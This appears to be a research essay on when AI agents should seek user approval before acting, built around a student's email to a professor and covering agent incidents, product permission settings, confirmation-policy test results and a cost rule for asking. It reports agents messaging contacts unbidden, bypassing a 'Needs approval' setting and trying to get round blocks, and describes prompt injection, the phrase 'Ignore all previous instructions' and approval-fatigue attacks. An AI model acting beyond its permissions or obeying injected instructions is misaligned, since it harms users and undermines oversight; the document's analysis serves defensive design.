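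This kind of check also limits how far a mistake can spread. In Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the software engineer Chris Boyd says that after he gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. With such a check, Boyd would have needed to see only the first few messages to know that something was wrong.

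### What incidents leave out

None of these cases matches the student's email, in which the agent carried out the user's request reasonably well. The Muse case is the closest, but Robb had not chosen the buyer, price or time. The incidents give strong reasons to ask when an agent fills in important details itself or affects somebody else, but much less reason to ask again when the user has already settled those details.

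We can't tell from these incidents, or from the complaints on Reddit, how common such events are. Newspapers don't report how many sales Muse arranged without trouble, and the 290 file reports don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Many incidents may also go unreported because the user is embarrassed or never finds out.

The largest gap in these records is actions that users didn't review but were happy with. When an agent sends a good email without asking, the user has no problem to report, and the log shows only that the email was sent. Companies could learn more by taking a sample of users whose agents sent an email without a preview and asking them whether they would have changed anything.

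A bad experience with an unapproved action doesn't always discourage people from delegating. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after a stranger came to his home. In October, he told the Associated Press that he would consider enabling it again, and he was already testing another company's agent.

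## What current products do when the user has already asked

A person who tries another company's agent, as Robb did, may find that it handles the same request very differently. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Two were the ordinary chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, which they connected to a test Gmail account and asked to draft and send an email. The others were ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, and two desktop agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which work on the user's files. The researchers repeated their tasks under every permission setting they could find, then withdrew the permission to see whether the agent lost its access.

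### Five agents compared

| Agent | When it asked | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission policy | No way to stop the prompts or approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission prompts for the remote browser | No permission settings for the browser |
| Claude chatbot | Under "Needs approval", but with exceptions | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
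| Claude Cowork | Before gaining access, for example to delete files in a folder | Could grant access but not withdraw it from that session |
| Codex | By default, before actions that needed permission | Could turn on automatic review for all tools in a session |

In ChatGPT's chat mode, a request never counted as approval. A student who told it to email a professor would still have to approve sending that email and every later one.

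Agent mode, from the same company, did the opposite. In the remote browser, it freely did things that needed permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. The test shows that users had no setting to control whether it asked. But opening a mailbox is a smaller step than sending a message from it, and a model can decide to ask without such a setting, so agent mode might not have sent the professor's email unseen.

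Claude came closest to treating a request as approval. It created an email draft without asking, although the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The tool call's record was labelled as requiring no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They got the same result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

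A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why the prompt never appeared, but the label confirms that its absence wasn't a display error. The inference was reasonable, since the researchers had asked for a draft, which is private and easy to delete. Michael and Roesner don't report that Claude ever sent an email this way. They object that the user had chosen to be asked about this specific action and could turn the inference off only by blocking the tool altogether.

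In Claude Cowork, one approval could last much longer than the user intended. A new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept theirs. Someone who let Cowork delete files in a folder could find no way to revoke that permission except by uninstalling the app. Codex's automatic review was off by default, but a user who turned it on could not keep manual approval just for email.

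Assistants from other companies also vary. Google says Gemini asks before sending a text message. Siri also asks by default, while Meta's Muse offers the "always allow" setting that Robb had chosen.

### Permission inferred from the request

Researchers have been exploring the idea that Claude gave as its explanation. Of the 21 proposed permission systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, five never have the user choose permissions. They predict what the agent may do from the context, which typically includes the user's request. If a student asks for an email to a professor, such a system might allow one message to that address and block everything else. This would defend well against overreach, because the agent could not also write to a classmate. It would not help P18, because the permission would cover any wording of the email.

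Only three of the 21 rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. IsolateGPT and GAAP save the user's answer and apply it to later requests. Prudentia asks the user on every request whether to override its default rules.

Several designs copy the choices that phones offer for app permissions, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". For payments, "Once" would let an agent pay for one ride to the airport at a price the user has seen, while "Always" would authorize it in advance to pay for other rides at prices nobody has checked. Choosing "Always" is risky because only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

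Wang and colleagues found no product that checks an agent's actions against the user's original prompt, a method they call intent anchoring. They take this as a sign that companies don't trust a model to judge what users want. The Claude result makes this less convincing, because a product can infer permission from a prompt without any visible indication. The finding also depends on a strict definition of intent anchoring, because Claude Code's automatic review, which Anthropic had described in March, shortly before their count, already took account of what the user had said.

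Their broader argument is better supported. All 21 products kept people involved in some way. Approval prompts were common, but 16 products also let users limit where the agent could work, and 14 let them write rules. These methods often rely on each other. A user who tires of prompts may click "always allow". Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks steadily expand what the agent may do, and nothing narrows it again.

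### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 distinguishes between an agent that pursues the wrong goal, for instance because a website has misled it, and one that understands the task but carries it out badly (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid the wrong goal, the agent should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To limit bad execution, it should control side effects and stay within its bounds.

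The advice about assumptions is useful for the professor's email because the agent has to guess what the student would want to include. But answering a clarifying question is not the same as approving the email.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said agents are expected to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. These two aims conflict in the case of an email, because the agent has to supply nearly all the wording, and sending it is the real-world effect the student requested. A designer could cite the same sentence to justify either sending the email or holding it back.

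OpenAI has a more specific rule for agents in use, which it calls a confirmation policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes this as written instructions about when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain communications. The word "certain" implies that some messages may be sent without a prompt. The policy applies to users by default. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) already listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for the company's first browser agent.

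In ChatGPT's chat mode, an action can't go ahead without the user's approval, whereas the confirmation policy relies on the model to remember it and apply it correctly. Wang and colleagues are scathing about rules of this kind, comparing them to asking an agent to promise to behave. That is too harsh for OpenAI's policy, because the company trains the model to follow it and has published test results. But relying on the model is a real weakness, and the incident with Yue's inbox shows what can happen when an agent loses an instruction.

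At the end of September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card covering dots, which are agents that run continuously and follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. Dots have their own confirmation policy, which ranks higher among their instructions than the equivalent policy does in Codex. Testers acting as attackers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy and retested some of the scenarios, including ones where the dot was told never to ask permission and to work entirely alone. It reports that the changes reduced the problems in those scenarios too, which suggests that a user can't turn confirmation off completely just by telling a dot not to ask.

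### How well the confirmation policy works

OpenAI tested the policy on tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales tools. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, though each could be completed safely. The table shows how often an attempt ended badly for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the policy.

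| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy greatly reduced Sol's mistakes, especially in purchases, where it cut unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes without the policy, so there were fewer to prevent. The policy still cut Astra's unauthorised transactions by more than a third, but it had little effect on messages.

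These figures don't show how often a model asks when it should, because an agent can also avoid a bad outcome by choosing the right item without asking. An agent that asked before every click would do very well on this test but be almost unusable. To show whether the policy makes the agent ask at the right times, OpenAI would need to report how many necessary and unnecessary questions the agent asked.

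The test also concerns actions that nobody had authorised. If an agent sent the professor's email as instructed, with no preview, that would probably count as a success, and P18's complaint would not appear in the table.

An approval system also depends on the agent accepting a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after automatic review had blocked an action. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of attempts, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did.

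#### Permission over a long period

Because dots run for a long time, OpenAI also tested how well they keep track of what a user has allowed. In 49 tasks, something changed partway through, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The dots behaved correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. The boundaries in the other four tasks were somewhat ambiguous.

They did less well when they had to work out the boundaries for themselves. In another test, a dot carried out a series of related tasks, and what it was authorised to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into another or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6 per cent of attempts with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent with ten. None of the breaches was severe, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user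 might not strongly object to them. Even so, it becomes less safe for an agent to treat an old request as permission the longer it works.

OpenAI's test of automatic review for dots assumed that a user's message can permit an action. The company took records of its employees' dots at work and had Astra edit them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of the user's message that had permitted it. The reviewing model was supposed to reject the action. It did slightly worse when the user's authorisation was ambiguous than in other kinds of cases.

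Under this design, explicit permission in the user's message is often enough. A reviewer that works as intended would therefore be unlikely to stop the professor's email, although the separate confirmation policy might still require the dot to ask.

### Magentic-UI's check, step by step

Michael and Roesner could observe the commercial agents only from the outside. Magentic-UI is an open-source research agent from Microsoft, and *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for the agent's approval check.

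The agent begins by writing a plan, which the user can edit and must accept before any work starts. Each action in the plan then goes through these steps:

1. The developer has already labelled every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.
2. If the label is "always", the agent asks the user. If it is "never", the action runs. If it is "maybe", a separate model decides whether to ask.
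3. The model receives the proposed action and the history of the task. It must consider whether the action could affect the user's safety or security, be hard to undo, affect privacy or important data, or have a significant effect on other people. One "yes" is enough to require approval.
4. When the model is unsure, its instructions are to require approval.
5. The user approves or refuses the action.

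In the instructions' examples, the agent needs approval to click a button that sends an email, submits a form or makes a purchase, or to type potentially sensitive information. It doesn't need approval to enter a harmless search query. The examples about files are less clear, because creating a file can belong to either group, depending on whether the user approved it.

The four considerations do not include whether the user asked for the action. The student should still get a prompt before the agent clicks Send, even after requesting the email and accepting a plan to send it. By then the finished text would be in the browser window, which the user can see and take control of. This is close to what P18 wanted. But Send is labelled "maybe", like any other button, so the prompt depends on the model recognising what the click will do.

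#### What 12 users thought of the prompts

Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether an annual aquarium pass would save money. They supported approval prompts for payments, and one also mentioned sending emails. Six thought a prompt before adding something to a shopping basket was unnecessary. Two were happy to have more prompts than needed so that they wouldn't miss an important decision.

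Three participants told the agent to change its plan and found it excessive when the agent then asked them to approve the new one, probably because the new plan mostly repeated what they had just said. An email is different because the agent writes most of the words. Four people also wanted an option besides approving or refusing, which would suit someone who likes an email except for one sentence.

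The prompts also helped one participant feel confident leaving several tasks to run while doing something else, because the system seemed to have many safeguards. Another said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat the purpose. If people trust an agent to stop before doing anything serious, they can ignore it until then, so a few well-chosen prompts may save more attention than they use.

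### Choices left to developers

Businesses can build their own agents on Amazon Bedrock, and the developer chooses which actions require the user's confirmation. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, when the agent decides to use one of these actions, Bedrock returns the action's name and the details it has collected. The action runs only if the user confirms. For the professor's email, those details could include the recipient, subject and body, but the developer decides how much of them to show.

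Amazon recommends asking the user to confirm some actions but leaves the choice to the developer. If the developer never turns confirmation on, the agent can act on the request alone. The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends, but does not require, that applications let a person refuse tool calls. Two shops could build their assistants on the same platform, and only one might show customers an order before placing it. Customers couldn't easily tell which one did until they had bought something.

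International guidance doesn't settle who should be responsible for asking. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. According to the report, responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and none of these can make agents reliable alone. That is a fair description of the industry, but sharing responsibility this way makes it easy for each company to assume that another will ask.

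### Prompts that guard against hidden instructions

Amazon's stated reason for confirmation is to protect against prompt injection, not to meet users' expectations or preferences. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an agent in text that the agent will read. AWS warns that an agent will follow an instruction contained in the information it retrieves, even if the user never intended the action.

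Suppose one of the student's meeting notes contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send a copy of everything to an outside address. Because the student did ask for an email, a program that checks only for a request might let it through. A preview that shows the extra recipient gives the student a chance to stop it. This reason for asking would apply even if every user said they were happy to have requested emails sent without a preview.

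Attackers can also exploit the wording of a request. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If an attacker has altered the file, the user has unknowingly authorised whatever it contains. A second model that checks the agent's actions against the request may detect no problem, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

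The risk of a successful attack has fallen quickly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 attacks against OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts in each scenario had an estimated 27.0 per cent chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary users face a much lower risk because these attacks were picked for their strength, but 8.5 per cent is still too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

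OpenAI's own test of dots had a better result. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly held back from a suspicious request and notified or asked the user. Asking was therefore part of the defence, and the test doesn't show how dots would have done without anyone to ask.

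A confirmation prompt gives no protection if the user approves the wrong action, so it works best alongside other limits. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' security tests, the user told Magentic-UI to read a private key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The agent still asked for permission. If the user approved, it tried to read the key but failed because the file was not there. Magentic-UI keeps its agents in isolated containers, away from most of the user's files, which limits the damage a careless approval can do.

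Security checks can also block an action that the user wants. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the sentence "Ignore all previous instructions", a common phrase in prompt injections. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks, although the researchers had written the request themselves and the email was harmless. A preview could have helped get the email sent by letting the user confirm that the words were their own.

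## Deciding when an agent should ask again

A designer who wants an agent to ask about only some requested actions needs a way to decide which ones. A good starting point is Horvitz's argument in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing, given its uncertainty about what the user wants.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

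Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

The program can do nothing, ask or act, and each choice has one value if the user wants the help and another if they don't. Horvitz weights the two values by their probabilities and picks the choice with the highest total. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the help, and usually worse when they do. The program should therefore do nothing when the user is unlikely to want the help, act when they are likely to, and ask in between. LookOut's users could set the two cut-offs themselves.

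In the case of the professor's email, the student has already said that they want an email sent. The remaining uncertainty is whether they want this particular email. The experiments also show that people often give the wrong answer when an agent asks, so the calculation has to allow for that. A simple version is that the agent should ask when

**p × q × L > c**

- **p** is the chance that the user would change or stop the action if they fully understood it.
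- **q** is the chance that the user's review catches the problem, if there is one.
- **L** is the loss if the action goes ahead with the problem.
- **c** is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user still misses some problems, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L plus c, the loss from asking. Asking is better when the loss it prevents, p × q × L, is greater than c.

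Zhou and colleagues point out that Horvitz's method deals with single decisions, and this rule has the same limit. It suits the last step before an agent sends an email, but their scheduling model is a better guide to checks during a long task.

### A worked example

Suppose L, the time the student would lose to a bad email, is 30 minutes, enough to write an apology and clear up the confusion. The experiment with four approval screens gives values for q and c. In it, people refused 45 per cent of unsafe actions with a plain prompt and 76 per cent with a linked summary of consequences.

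| | Plain prompt | Linked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a problem (q) | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Cost of asking (c) | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Asking breaks even when p is | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Net gain when p is 5% | 0.40 minutes | 0.58 minutes |
| Net gain when p is 0.2% | −0.24 minutes | −0.51 minutes |

The plain prompt takes 16.3 seconds, which is 2.0 per cent of 0.45 × 30 minutes (810 seconds), so it is worth showing when p is above 2.0 per cent. If the student would object to one email in 20, both screens are worth showing, and the summary saves more time. Because the summary takes twice as long, it is the better choice only when p is above about 3 per cent.

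If the student has already read and approved the text, p might be as low as 0.2 per cent, which is too low for either screen to be worth the interruption.

The result depends heavily on L. If a two-minute follow-up message would fix the mistake, the plain prompt is worthwhile only when p is above 30 per cent. The threshold falls to 0.2 per cent if the mistake would lose the user five hours. Irreversibility raises L by ruling out quick repairs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly concludes, without a formula, that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand.

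#### How far to trust the numbers

The values of q and c come from a study of policy violations, so q in particular could be too high or too low for a student reading their own email.

The rule also leaves out wrongful refusals. Participants refused 8 per cent of legitimate actions with the plain prompt and 14 per cent with the summary. If each of these refusals wasted two minutes, the net gain at p = 5 per cent would fall from 24 seconds to about 15 with the plain prompt, and from 35 to about 19 with the summary. The rule leaves out approval fatigue too, which could matter more.

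The rule also leaves out a benefit of asking. It counts only losses from bad results, but P18 wanted a chance to reconsider and named nothing wrong with the email. If a student values having the final say, asking benefits them even when they change nothing. A designer could add this benefit to the left-hand side, although nobody has measured how many seconds of interruption it is worth.

#### Finding p from real use

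A value of p above 2 per cent is quite plausible for text the user hasn't seen. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. But medical replies need unusual care, the models were older than today's, and many of the edits may have been too small to justify an L of 30 minutes.

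A company can estimate p × q without measuring each separately by showing previews to a sample of users and recording the share of emails they change or stop, since that share includes only the problems people caught. The count should exclude minor edits, such as corrected commas, and refusals that users later reverse. With L at 30 minutes, a plain prompt is worthwhile if users make a serious change to about 0.9 per cent of emails, and the slower summary is worthwhile at about 1.8 per cent.

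### Four designs for the student's email

A designer can also raise q with a better display and lower c with a quicker one. The table compares four designs.

| Design | For the student | Main failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview with editing | Reads the finished email and can change it before it goes | Skims a fluent draft and misses a problem | Point out what the agent added or assumed |
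| Undo window | Has a short time to cancel after the agent orders the email | Isn't watching, or notices after delivery | Start the countdown when the student opens the notice |
| Narrow rule | Lets the agent email named people, or spend up to a set amount, without asking | The rule covers a message the student didn't foresee | Limit its subject, number of uses and duration |
| One approval for a batch | Approves several similar emails together | Approves the list without reading every item | Group only near-identical emails and show the differences |

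#### Preview with editing

Wang and colleagues found more than one way to let users make changes. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users approve, edit or reject an action, and the coding agent Devin lets them comment on its plan.

How much a preview helps depends on how carefully the user reads it. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular users of AI described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. One began to check more carefully only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A badly judged email to a professor can be fluent, so the user wouldn't see such an obvious sign that something was wrong.

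The screen can highlight the places where a problem is most likely. For the student's email, it could mark the recipient's address, anything taken from the meeting notes and any promise the student hadn't mentioned. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends quoting the user's original limits word for word and linking each stated consequence to the evidence for it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. A student who sees "cannot be recalled" beside the Send button may read more slowly.

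#### Undo window

An undo window costs a satisfied user almost nothing, so it can be worthwhile even if it catches few mistakes.

A message is much harder to undo after it has been delivered. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility for agents' actions. An action is exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message delivered to outsiders is in the least reversible class, even if the sender can delete it later.

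Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that somebody else had since edited, they erased the later work. A merge kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. An Undo button for a shared document should therefore check for later edits first.

#### Narrow rules

Yan's participants could set only one rule for all sending and publishing. A narrower rule might let the agent send meeting times to the student's project group but require it to ask before writing to anyone else. Someone who often books rides might let the agent book any ride up to $40 without asking.

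To enforce such a rule, software has to check the details of each action. Yan's own program sorts tools by their descriptions and doesn't check the inputs to each call, so it couldn't distinguish a $12 purchase from a $1,200 one. Yan describes another system, Conleash, that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs.

Even a precise rule can be wrong for later cases. Yan also cites tests of Janus, an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. In those tests, a rule that suited one case did not always suit the next. A rule that allows messages to the project group would also allow an angry one. A limit of $40 per ride would allow 20 rides, unless it came with a weekly total. A standing rule would work poorly for emails to the professor, because the student will probably send only a few, each different from the others.

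#### One approval for a batch

Suppose the student wants to send the same meeting time to four teammates. Asking for approval once, on a screen that shows the shared text and all four addresses, would save three interruptions. *Authorization Closure Graph* allows group approval but separates shared details from those that belong to one action. If the student corrects the meeting time, the correction applies to all four emails, but a change to one address affects only that email.

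Waghmare and Sufi's study illustrates the risk of larger batches. To check their classification of tools, one of the two authors approved 139 AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some of the ratings turned out to be wrong, including one for a browser tool where the AI had missed an option to write a file. A batch screen should let the user remove or open any item, and it should not list the professor's email fifth among reminders.

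### When the user is away

If the agent finishes the email while the student is asleep, a prompt may go unanswered all night. Code changes proposed by agents can also go unreviewed for hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such changes. The median time from proposal to review was 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the second half.

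A delay like this can matter far more than the 16 seconds in the worked example. If the student needs the professor's answer before a deadline the next morning, holding the email could do more harm than sending it with an awkward sentence. The best time to settle this is when the student makes the request and is still there to answer. The agent could ask, "If I can't reach you by eight, should I send it or keep it as a draft?" Unless the student chooses to send it, the agent should save the draft and leave a notice, because silence from someone who hasn't seen the question is not consent.

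The notice has to stay visible if the user ignores it. When a user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited, showed an apology and disappeared. This was harmless because, at worst, the calendar stayed closed. If a question about an email disappeared in the same way, the student might think the email had been sent.

A waiting email can also go out of date. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a system that stores the text of a message when the delay is short, but checks it against the latest context before delivery. If the delay is hours or days, the system stores no text and decides afresh at the set time. If the professor answers the student's question in an overnight email to the whole class, the agent should notice this before it shows the student the draft at breakfast. It should check again just before sending, in case the student takes an hour to approve the draft.

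### Approval of one exact action

A confirmation step protects the student only if the agent sends the email they approved. If the agent later rewrites a paragraph or switches to a different address for the professor, the student hasn't approved the email it sends. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on coding agents which found that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

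The simplest protection is to cancel every approval after any change, but users soon tire of being asked again. *Authorization Closure Graph*, from September 2026, proposes a more selective method. Its software records what the user has permitted, the facts the agent has looked up, and the conclusions that follow from them. Every entry has a version number and links to the entries it depends on. When one entry changes, only the entries that depend on it lapse.

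For example, if a user allows an agent to spend up to $100 on a flight and the airline quotes $80, the agent can pay without asking again. If the quote rises to $120, the agent has to ask the user to raise the limit. If the agent is booking for two passengers and only the second passenger's fare has changed, the user's permission still covers the first booking.

The method handles new consequences in three ways:

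- **Inherit:** a detail that adds nothing new is covered by the permission the user has already given.
- **Bounded:** a detail such as the $80 fare is covered if it stays within a limit the user set.
- **Confirm:** a new consequence needs its own approval. If a user pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate, they must separately accept the loss of the remaining $152.

Just before acting, the software checks that every entry it relied on is still current.

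The wording of the email to the professor would normally belong under "confirm", because the student set no limits that could settle it in advance. If the agent later corrects the address, it should show the new address and ask again, but the student shouldn't have to reread the whole text. A screen that shows only the change takes less time to read and makes the change harder to miss.

The researchers tested the method with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks. The models took at least one unsafe action in 75 of the 492 attempts without the method, and in 8 with it. In a separate test, permissions or facts changed before the agent acted, and the agent could get answers to at most four missing requirements. Reusing old approvals produced a safe and successful result in 25 per cent of cases. Starting again from nothing did no better, because the agent ran out of questions before it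 could take many legitimate actions. The selective method succeeded in 91.7 per cent of cases.

These results show that the bookkeeping works, but not how people would respond to it, because a model played the customer in the main test and the second test used prepared answers. The method also relies on developers to record correctly which details depend on which, and this is much easier for fares than for the tone of an email.

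### How too many prompts can reduce safety

The cost rule treats each question separately, but every question takes up some of the same person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how asking more often can make a system less safe.

Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be difficult, and judged that 83 needed approval or should not run at all. Software gave each action a risk score and sent actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of a correct decision fell by two percentage points with each review, to 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

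If the software refers too few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones run without review, but if it refers too many, the reviewer is worn out when the dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting referred 64 per cent of actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while referring every action let 57 per cent through. When the reviewer could manage 50 reviews before tiring, the safest setting rose to 72 per cent of actions.

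Turan used a simulated reviewer, not human participants, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. The model shows that the best level of asking can be below 100 per cent, but a designer shouldn't copy the 64 per cent figure.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence from human reviewers. Over about seven months, their 400 reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of agents' code changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second, when they also wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

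If fatigue works even roughly as Turan assumes, c is larger than the time spent on one prompt. In the worked example, with p at 5 per cent and L at 30 minutes, an unnecessary prompt that lowers q by two percentage points adds 1.8 seconds of expected loss to each later question. Over 20 later questions, this adds up to 36 seconds, about twice the time spent on the plain prompt itself. The loss is greater still if the user stops reviewing prompts altogether. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts push people to choose "always allow", after which nobody reviews anything.

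Attackers could exploit approval fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of such an attack, when the software referred 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it referred 26 per cent, the attack began to work only at about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, and that Microsoft wants agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

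Considering reversibility alone may not reduce the number of prompts by much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs under different policies. A policy based mainly on their reversibility classes would have asked 1,904 times, while one that asked before any action that changes something would have asked 1,895 times. To cut prompts substantially, a designer also has to consider p and leave out questions that the user has in effect already answered.

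An agent can also ask too rarely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what a system is doing and become less able to step in. If an agent asks only once a month, the user may read the request carefully but no longer know the background. The request should therefore explain enough for someone who hasn't followed the work.

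### When a clear instruction is enough

A student who tells an agent to "send it once you've written it" has given a clear instruction. If the agent asks a question first, the student may reasonably feel that it hasn't done what they asked. Horvitz's analysis gives this objection some support, since when the user wants an action, asking first is usually worth less than acting.

The instruction makes the goal clear but not the wording. Bansal and colleagues argue that if the agent may have misunderstood a stated goal, the user also needs a way to check. A preview delays the email by less than a minute and the student can still send it, but an email sent at once can't be taken back. The objection fails for a first email to a professor, written from notes the student may not remember well.

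It succeeds when the student has already decided everything that matters. They may have dictated the message, read the final draft before saying "send", or set limits that the action stays within, as with the $80 fare. In these cases p is very small and another question is mostly a nuisance.

The objection also succeeds when the student has said they don't want a preview. "Send it without showing me" clearly says this, whereas "send it once you've written it" may only mean "don't leave it in my drafts". The student knows better than the agent how much a clumsy email would matter to them and is entitled to take the risk, so an agent that still asks is replacing the student's judgement with its designer's.

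That permission has limits, because the student can accept a risk only for themselves. If the draft repeats something a teammate asked to keep private, the teammate bears the loss, so the agent should leave it out or ask. It should also ask if something comes up that the student couldn't have had in mind, such as an extra recipient named only in a hidden instruction in the notes.

When the meaning of "send it" is unclear, the agent can ask "Do you want to see it first?" instead of guessing. Asking once at the start, while the student is still at the screen, takes a few seconds. The agent could also apply the answer to later emails of the same kind, as long as the student can easily change it.
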